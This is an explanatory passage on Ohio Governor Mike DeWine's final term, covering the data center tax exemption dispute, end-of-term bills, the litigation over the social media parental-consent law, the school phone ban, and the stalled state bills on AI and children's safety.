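Many more data centers, the warehouses of computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence, came to Ohio, and DeWine disagreed with his party's legislative leaders about them. The state's Tax Credit Authority could exempt companies that build data centers from sales tax on equipment and construction materials. The 2025 budget would have barred new exemptions from October 1 of that year, but DeWine vetoed that provision. The veto was one of 67 line-item vetoes announced in the Ohio Governor's Office's *Governor DeWine Signs FY’26-’27 Operating Budget* (2025). In his veto message, DeWine argued that Ohio was competing with other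 states for technology jobs and investment, had to stay at the forefront of fields such as artificial intelligence, and had already gained billions of dollars in construction work.

The legislature had already overridden one of his property tax vetoes, and in March 2026 its leaders planned to override this veto too, according to WYSU's *Ohio GOP leaders plan override of DeWine's veto* (2026). Huffman told WOUB, a public broadcaster in Athens, that data center companies should not get special treatment when they buy building materials. Senate President Rob McColley added that the companies no longer needed the exemption because the state had recently let them build their own power supply. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Meta wrote to Huffman that ending the exemption abruptly would endanger projects, WYSU (2026) reported. The legislature did not override the veto.

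The exemption then turned out to cost far more than anyone in the debate had assumed. Policy Matters Ohio's *Another chance to stop data center sales tax exemption* (2026), which urged an override, put the cost at more than $140 million a year, close to the state's own forecast of $136 million for fiscal 2025. The actual figure was nearly $1.6 billion, according to 560 The Answer's *Ohio suspends data center tax break as tech firms face pressure*. The error weakens DeWine's case for the veto, since he had weighed the exemption's benefits against a small fraction of its cost.

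In the spring of 2026 DeWine stopped granting the exemption to new applicants. His office cited the exemption's growing use and a new legislative study of data centers, AM 870 The Answer reported. DeWine still supported the industry and said about $37 billion of investment in 2024 and 2025 had been worthwhile. Business groups and labor unions warned that the pause would send projects to other states.

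The freeze does not affect existing agreements. Amazon, Meta and Google have contracts that run until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058, as Donaldson (2026) reported in *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers*. The state's development director suggested trying to renegotiate, but conceded that the companies would do what suited their business, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026).

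Legislators have not settled the question either. House Bill 646 would have regulated data centers' water use, created a separate class of electricity rates for them and capped local tax breaks at 50%. It failed in June because House members objected to extending the sales tax exemption. Senate Bill 374, from one Republican and one Democrat, would end new exemptions starting in October 2027. It had its first hearing on November 17 and has until the end of December to pass. In August DeWine said the decision belonged to the next governor, Donaldson reported in *DeWine: Ohio data center tax break is for next governor to decide on* (2026).

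### The end of the term

Ohio bars a governor from serving more than two consecutive terms. In late May 2026 DeWine endorsed Vivek Ramaswamy, a biotechnology entrepreneur and the Republican nominee, over Acton, his former health director. Acton won on November 3 and will take office on January 11, 2027. She has promised to continue the moratorium on executions, which puts her closer to DeWine on the death penalty than Ramaswamy is. She also wants to halt new data centers unless they meet conditions such as paying their own costs and hiring union labor, though Donaldson notes that much of this would need the legislature's help.

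DeWine has continued to differ from many Republicans on immigration. Thousands of Haitians had settled in his native Springfield, and in 2024 he rejected Trump's false claim that they were eating residents' pets. In August 2026 he argued in *The New York Times* for combining strict enforcement with more legal immigration and continued protection for people fleeing humanitarian crises.

Republican legislators are now hurrying to pass bills before Acton takes office. On November 24 DeWine signed three, according to Newsroom America's *DeWine Signs Bills Creating Roy Rogers Day, Expanding Jail Commissary Uses* (2026). Senate Bill 214 removes silencers and sawed-off firearms from "dangerous ordnance," a class of weapons that Ohio restricts more tightly than ordinary guns. House Bill 397 gives jails more ways to spend the profits from their shops, and House Bill 13 honors the singing cowboy Roy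 Rogers. Days earlier DeWine had said he would consider how the gun bills affected law enforcement (Donaldson, *Gov. DeWine says he will consider law enforcement angle of gun bills*, 2026).

The legislature has also passed more contentious bills, which Buchanan (2026) describes in *What we're watching at the Ohio Statehouse as term nears end*. Senate Bill 278 would lower the minimum age for carrying a concealed weapon from 21 to 18. House Bill 324 could stop doctors from prescribing abortion pills by telemedicine. House Bill 347 would require a 24-hour wait before an abortion, although a judge has blocked a similar rule under the 2023 amendment.

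On December 3, DeWine would not say what he planned to do with some controversial bills, Ingles (2026) reported in *Gov. Mike DeWine not hinting if he'll sign some controversial bills*. Once a bill reaches him, he has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, according to the county commissioners' association's *Governor officially receives bills, clock begins* (CCAO, 2025). If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature. Legislators can override a veto only until their term ends on December 31, so they would have little time to do so.

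## Phones, social media and artificial intelligence

As attorney general, DeWine pursued adults who used the internet to abuse children, and as governor he sought to regulate the companies whose products children use. In early 2023, Lieutenant Governor Jon Husted proposed the administration's first such measure, which would require social media companies to get a parent's permission before a child opens an account.

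### Parental consent for social media

DeWine signed the Social Media Parental Notification Act on July 4, 2023, as part of that year's state budget. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the law covers websites and apps whose users can interact socially, build a profile, keep a list of connections and post content for others to see. The site or app must also be aimed at children under 16 or likely to attract them, which a court can judge from features such as music, advertisements and cartoon characters. The law exempts sites where users interact only by reviewing products or by commenting on stories from established news outlets.

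Before a child under 16 can use a covered site, the company must:

1. get consent from a parent or guardian by one of several methods listed in the law;
2. show the parent what tools the site has for moderating or censoring content;
3. confirm the consent by mail or telephone.

Without consent, the company must keep the child off the site. Only the attorney general can sue, and fines could reach $210,000 over the first 90 days and $10,000 for each day after that.

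Ohio defended the act partly as a rule about contracts. A child who opens an account agrees to terms of service, and Facebook's terms, for example, let Meta show a user's name and picture next to advertisements. The state also pointed to research linking social media to poor sleep, anxiety and depression. The appeals court's lead opinion acknowledged that most of this research shows only correlation, but said some experiments suggested that social media causes harm.

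NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, sued on January 5, 2024, ten days before the law was due to take effect. Judge Algenon Marbley blocked the law within days and struck it down in April 2025. He held that it restricted speech protected by the First Amendment based on each site's content. It therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Marbley found the law far too broad because it would cover thousands of sites, including Goodreads, where people discuss books. He also found it unconstitutionally vague.

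On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit reversed the district judge by two votes to one. Judge Eric Clay called the consent requirement a "marginal burden" aimed precisely at the problem Ohio had identified, according to CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*. Andy Wilson, who had succeeded Dave Yost as attorney general, called the decision "a win for Ohio families" in the Ohio Attorney General's *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026).

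The victory was narrower than Wilson's statement suggested, because the two judges in the majority disagreed on why Ohio should win. NetChoice's *Motion to Stay Issuance of Mandate* (2026) describes the split; it is one side's account but cites the opinions page by page. Clay applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the law passed it. Judge Alice Batchelder thought NetChoice had not shown enough about the individual sites to have the whole law thrown out, and she did not decide whether it was constitutional. Clay and the dissenting judge, Kevin Ritz, both rejected her reasoning. Ohio therefore won without a majority of the panel finding that the law satisfies the First Amendment, which gives legislators little guidance for writing the next such law.

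The full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in early August (MediaPost, *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law*, 2026). On August 17 the court put its ruling on hold so that NetChoice could ask the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case (MLex, *NetChoice gets time to seek Supreme Court review*, 2026). NetChoice was still preparing its petition in October (MediaPost, *NetChoice To SCOTUS*, 2026). Ohio has never been able to enforce its law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has already written that a similar Mississippi law is probably unconstitutional, but he voted to let Mississippi enforce it for now.

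### Phones in schools

DeWine had more success with phones in schools, where the state could regulate students' behavior rather than technology companies. House Bill 250, which he signed in May 2024, required every public school district to adopt a phone policy by July 1, 2025. The policy had to limit phone use during school hours as much as possible, but each district could decide how. One school might collect phones in the morning while another allowed them at lunch.

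House Bill 96, the state budget DeWine signed on June 30, 2025, ended that discretion by requiring districts to ban students from using phones throughout the school day by January 1, 2026. It made exceptions for students who need a phone because of a disability or to monitor a health condition.

In his *State of the State Address* (2026) DeWine called the change in schools "miraculous" and said that lunchrooms were loud with conversation again. He gave no figures for the ban's effect on grades, discipline or mental health. The statewide deadline had passed only ten weeks before, so it was too early for useful test results, though some schools had banned phones sooner. Later results will also be hard to interpret, because other changes could raise test scores too. Ohio was also retraining its reading teachers, and from the fall of 2026 it required every district to have a plan for reducing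 absences.

### Artificial intelligence policies for schools

In February 2024 Husted released a toolkit to help school districts decide how students and teachers should use artificial intelligence. InnovateOhio, the technology office he led, produced it with aiEDU, a nonprofit that promotes teaching about AI. The toolkit was optional for districts and offered guidance on matters such as privacy and cheating.

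House Bill 96 made having a policy compulsory, in two steps:

1. The Department of Education and Workforce had to produce a model policy on AI in schools by December 31, 2025.
2. Every school district, along with the state's charter schools (which Ohio calls community schools) and its science and technology schools, had to adopt its own policy by July 1, 2026.

The law lets districts adopt the state's model policy or write their own. It does not require them to teach students about AI or buy any AI product. Districts can comply whether they ban chatbots or give every student an account, so counting the policies adopted would be a poor way to learn what happens in classrooms. Husted had left the administration by then. DeWine appointed him to the U.S. Senate in January 2025 and chose Jim Tressel, the former Ohio State football coach, as the new lieutenant governor.

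### The requests of March 2026

DeWine gave his last State of the State address on March 10, 2026, and spent most of it on children. He called social media "a thief" that takes time from sleep, books and play. He said a growing number of teenagers use it for more than seven hours a day, and that 60% of children aged eight to 17 worry about someone using AI to make inappropriate pictures of them. He did not say where the figures came from. Seven hours is twice the 2021 average of three and a half hours a day for eighth and tenth graders, according to evidence in the Sixth Circuit case.

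DeWine said parents were best placed to deal with most of these problems, but that some needed a change in the law. He asked the General Assembly to:

- make it a crime to possess, create or distribute AI-generated child sexual abuse material;
- make technology companies criminally and civilly liable when their AI encourages or helps anyone to commit suicide, self-harm or violence;
- require phone and technology companies to turn on parental controls automatically.

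Legislators gave these requests the loudest applause of the speech, WYSU reported. Several bills already addressed some of the same issues. The table draws on WCPO's *Why Ohio doesn't have any artificial intelligence regulations*, a May 2026 survey of the pending bills.

| Bill | What it would do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 163 | Ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material, require watermarks on AI images and videos, and punish identity fraud by AI replica | Third-degree felony for the abuse material |
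| House Bill 786 | Ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Up to a second-degree felony, with as much as eight years in prison and a $15,000 fine |
| House Bill 524 | Penalize developers whose AI models encourage self-harm or violence | Civil penalty of up to $50,000 per violation |
| House Bill 185 | Give people ownership of their own image, so that a malicious deepfake infringes it | Civil penalties of tens of thousands of dollars |

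**Abuse material.** DeWine asked legislators for a law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material much like Senate Bill 163, sponsored by Republicans Louis Blessing and Terry Johnson. The bill covers everything he requested on this subject and adds rules on watermarks and identity fraud. Federal law already covers much of this material, and by April 2026 federal prosecutors had convicted a Columbus man of creating it. But county prosecutors, who handle many of the cases from the state's Crimes Against Children Initiative, can charge only state crimes. Enough Abuse, an advocacy group, counted Ohio among five states with no law against such images.

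A state ban has to be written carefully because in 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show minors, reasoning that no child was abused in making them. Bans on images that alter a photograph of a real child, or on images that are legally obscene, are more likely to survive a court challenge. The watermark rule raises a separate difficulty because it would apply to lawful pictures too.

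**Suicide and violence.** House Bill 524 comes closest to what DeWine wanted from AI companies, but it has no criminal penalties. It also applies to developers, while DeWine spoke of "tech companies," which could include a business that builds another company's model into its own app. He wanted the attorney general and county prosecutors to have "clear legal tools." Without them, the state would have to stretch older laws to cover a new product, as DeWine did when he sued the opioid companies.

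Criminal liability would be harder to write into law than a civil penalty. Prosecutors normally have to prove that a defendant acted knowingly or recklessly, and no one at the company chooses each sentence a chatbot produces. Legislators could tie the crime to a decision by executives, such as keeping a model in service after they learned it was encouraging users to kill themselves. DeWine did not go into that detail in his speech.

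DeWine wanted parents to be able to see and limit what their children look at, when and for how long, but none of the bills in WCPO's survey would require parental controls by default. Such a requirement may be easier to defend in court than the 2023 consent law. NetChoice itself argues that parents should supervise their children with the tools already available, and a default setting would put those tools in front of more parents. NetChoice could still object to a government order to install them, especially if the default blocked lawful material until a parent changed it.

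DeWine did not ask for rules on political deepfakes, although they were already appearing in Ohio campaigns. A conservative group published an AI video that showed Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who took DeWine's Senate seat in 2006, refusing to leave a birthday party. Craig Reidel, who won a Republican primary for the state Senate, sent out a mailer with an AI-generated picture of his opponent among drag queens. WCPO found no AI disclaimer on either. A bipartisan 2024 bill to require disclaimers on AI-generated election material did not pass.

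### Why the bills stalled

House Speaker Matt Huffman, a Republican, said on the day of the speech that regulating AI would not be a quick fix and questioned whether the state had the constitutional authority to require parental controls, WYSU reported. Senate President Rob McColley, also a Republican, was more supportive of a ban on abuse material and told WCPO in May that he hoped the legislature would act by the end of the year. The Senate passed Senate Bill 163 on May 20, leaving the decision to the House.

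Some of the hesitation came from Democrats. Nickie Antonio, the Senate Democratic leader, wanted to protect children from sexual material but warned against "knee-jerk" laws that legislators had not studied. Huffman likewise said members found the technology hard to understand. None of the bills drew much public opposition.

Legislators also had reason to expect lawsuits. AI companies have repeatedly argued that the First Amendment protects their products, and House Bill 524 would punish a company for the words its model produces. Courts have not settled how far that protection goes. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage in a case over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech. The same year, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check their visitors' ages, and House Bill 96 brought a similar rule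 to Ohio. The Supreme Court's ruling offers less support for restricting social media and chatbots, since most of what they show children is speech that a state cannot forbid them to see.

Huffman also questioned whether AI is a matter for the states. The Constitution's commerce clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and Huffman noted that an Ohio rule on AI would have effects outside Ohio. He cited an 1824 Supreme Court decision to argue that Congress probably has the right to step in, according to the Ohio House's *White House AI framework draws lawmakers' attention*. He was not entirely comfortable with this, and complained that the federal government had "far overreached" since Ohio became a state in 1803.

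Congress can very likely regulate AI, but that power alone does not require Ohio to wait. States may generally pass laws on subjects that Congress could regulate but has not, as long as the laws do not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce too heavily. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A rule about chatbots used by people in Ohio could survive on similar grounds, though a company that had to change its model nationwide would have an argument against it.

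### Federal preemption

Under federal preemption, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In 2025 the U.S. Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, House Republicans considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, and Ohio legislators from both parties objected, according to State Affairs' *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws* (2025).

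President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that restricts some federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers too "onerous." The stated reason was that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance too hard, particularly for start-ups. The order also calls for Congress to set a national standard that would override state laws. Members of both parties in Ohio again pushed back, according to WDTN's *Ohio lawmakers push back on White House AI resolution* (2025).

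An executive order cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. But the administration can make a state law expensive to defend. By May 2026, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were both challenging a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems.

The order is a weak reason to delay a ban on abuse material. It calls on Congress to leave state child-safety laws in place, according to DC Journal's *AI regulatory governance in 2026*, and WCPO noted that a state ban would largely repeat what federal law already forbids. House Bill 524 is more vulnerable to being overridden because it would protect adults as well as children, as would DeWine's request, which covered harm to "anyone." Congress could preserve the part that protects children and override the rest.

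Dani Isaacsohn, the Democratic leader in the Ohio House, agreed with Huffman that rules on AI should ideally come from Washington. Unlike Huffman, he concluded that it was up to the states to protect children, because he did not believe Congress would pass anything useful. He accused congressional Republicans and the White House of being "bought and paid for" by technology billionaires.

DeWine's March address did not mention Trump's order or federal preemption. He evidently thought Ohio could still legislate, since he asked for new state laws three months after the order, but he did not explain how they would fit with federal policy. The speech treated AI as a threat to personal safety, especially children's, and did not discuss job losses or the possibility that people could lose control of very capable AI systems. When he vetoed limits on the data center tax break in 2025, DeWine had presented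 AI mainly as a source of investment. The two positions are compatible, since a state can encourage an industry to invest and still punish it for harm, but they leave out much of AI policy.

By November 2026, Ohio still had no substantial AI regulation (Trau, 2026, *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*). Eight AI bills were waiting in the House Technology and Innovation Committee, and major legislation was unlikely to pass before the term ended (Ford, 2026, *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers approach December deadline*). Senate Bill 163 has gone further than most, but it will die too unless the House approves it by December 31, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it after DeWine leaves office.
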